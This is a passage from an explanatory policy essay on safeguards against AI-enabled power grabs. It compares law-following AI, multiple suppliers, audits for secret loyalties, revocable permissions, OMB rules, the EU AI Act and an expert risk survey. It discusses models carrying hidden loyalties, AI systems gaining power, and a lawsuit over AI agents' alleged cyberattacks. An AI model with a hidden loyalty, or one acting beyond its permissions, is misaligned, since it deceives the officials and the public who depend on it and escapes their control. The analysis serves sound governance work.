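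Automatic compliance with court orders would prevent officials from stalling after they lose in court. But anyone who could forge orders, or break into the system that delivers them, could control part of an agency. The courts would need a secure way to issue orders and correct mistakes, and agencies would need a way to question an order that looked false.

These tools restrain leaders only if Congress and the courts get accurate information. The executive branch runs the systems that produce that information, so officials could cut off the updates or move controversial work to a system that doesn't send any. Congress could make this illegal, but it would first have to notice the problem and want to act.

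Congress and the courts should also avoid depending on the same model as the executive. If all three used one developer's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could bias the advice given to the president, a congressional committee's investigation of that advice, and a judge's research on any resulting case.

### Where the safeguards conflict

The table shows how each proposal would probably affect those who could gain power. It also includes two opposite options for who controls AI: letting developers refuse some government uses, and giving the state full control of the models.

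| Proposal | Political leaders | Developers | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower adoption | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains |
| Law-following AI | Restrains | Could strengthen, if their training decides doubtful cases | Restrains, if the training works |
| Approval by Congress | Restrains | Restrains somewhat | Restrains somewhat |
| Several suppliers | Strengthens, unless several models must agree | Restrains | Restrains, if the models differ |
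| Audits for secret loyalties | Restrains those who would plant them | Restrains | Might reveal some hidden aims |
| Published rules of behaviour | Restrains, if they cover government versions | Restrains somewhat | Makes misbehaviour easier to recognise |
| Revocable permissions | Could strengthen | Little effect | Restrains |
| Better AI for courts and legislatures | Restrains | Could strengthen, through dependence | Restrains somewhat |
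| Developers may refuse uses | Restrains | Strengthens | Little effect |
| Full state control | Strengthens | Restrains | Little effect |

Anthropic restrained the Pentagon by using its right to refuse, but another company could use the same right to protect its own business or help a politician it liked.

Under full state control, the government would own the models and run their training, so no company executive could threaten to withhold them. But a president could then order his own staff to retrain a model that refused him, without an outside company's agreement. The models could also still have secret loyalties.

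Congress could avoid either extreme by setting the limits itself. Neither the company nor the president could then change them alone, and voters could remove the legislators who wrote them. O'Keefe thinks Congress should settle many of these questions, including whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons, though he doubts it could anticipate every choice. Until Congress acts, a developer's refusal may be one of the few limits a president can't lift alone.

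Another conflict is between preventing leaders from removing limits and letting people correct them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether military AI should have legal constraints that commanders can't easily override, and whether an enemy could exploit them. For example, an enemy that knew a system would never fire near a hospital could park a missile launcher beside one. A rule could also be badly written, and the people who discovered the fault might not be allowed to fix it.

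One partial solution is to make it easy to stop an AI system and hard to give it more power. A single official could suspend the system, but giving it new powers or changing its legal limits would require the consent of several independent bodies. The power to suspend would need exceptions. If the system's job was to report abuses to Congress, a minister who could suspend it on his own could hide his own misconduct.

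### Rules already in force

US federal guidance deals mainly with ordinary failures. In April 2025 OMB issued two memos, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They require human oversight, testing and monitoring for high-impact AI, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Agencies buying AI should seek contract terms that make it easier to move their data and models to another supplier.

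The OMB rules could prevent some wrongful refusals and reduce lock-in. They don't require AI to refuse unlawful orders or reserve any function for Congress to approve, and they don't cover national security systems. Because OMB is part of the president's office, an administration can rewrite them without Congress.

A contract clause allowing "any lawful use", like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, restricts only the supplier and doesn't require the AI to follow the law. A model that never refused anything would satisfy the clause. If a model refused orders it classified as unlawful, that could cause a dispute whenever the government's lawyers considered those orders lawful. O'Keefe says it remains contested what these clauses allow and who decides.

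On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Outside audits could help detect a secret loyalty in a model if the auditors had enough access. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and its main commitments concern what happens inside companies, so they don't stop a president from misusing a model that has passed its audit.

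Lawsuits may deter companies from breaking some voluntary promises. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November after several alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the court accepts the claim that OpenAI misled the public, other companies will have more reason to keep their public commitments, including those in the accord.

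The European Union's AI Act goes further for civilian government. It classes many uses of AI in policing, migration, courts and public benefits as high-risk. Public authorities must assign trained people to oversee these systems and, for most of them, assess the effect on fundamental rights before use. Developers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Because the Act is binding law, a national leader can't cancel it alone but could enforce it weakly.

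The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers many of the uses most likely to help a coup or start a war. Changes that took effect in July 2026 also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government could build a great deal of AI into its agencies before then.

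### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Experts considered the next five years both without additional measures against AI risks and with "pragmatic" ones.

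The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization was 18% without additional measures and 11% with them. It was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with these measures. The estimate for competition between developers or states fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One expert said that power is hard to disperse because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

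The 18% estimate covers more than coups, because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean the worldwide collapse of democracy, more than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in financial losses, though a country could recover from a loss of that size. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 12% to 25%.

The experts may have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization.

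The study's results imply an average estimate between 5% and 10% for *loss of human agency and autonomy* with mitigation, because all 24 risks remained at 5% or above and this one wasn't among the five above 10%. One expert estimated 10% without mitigation and 5% with it, and expected cheap measures to do little about gradual disempowerment. The category covers people who rely on AI in their own lives as well as officials who lose control of decisions.

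The study doesn't show which safeguards would work. Saeri and colleagues defined pragmatic mitigation only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so one expert may have imagined audits and another a new law. When asked who should act, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down for safety is put at a disadvantage to its competitors. It recommends enforceable rules, but governments would have to write and enforce them, and some of the safeguards above are meant to restrain governments.
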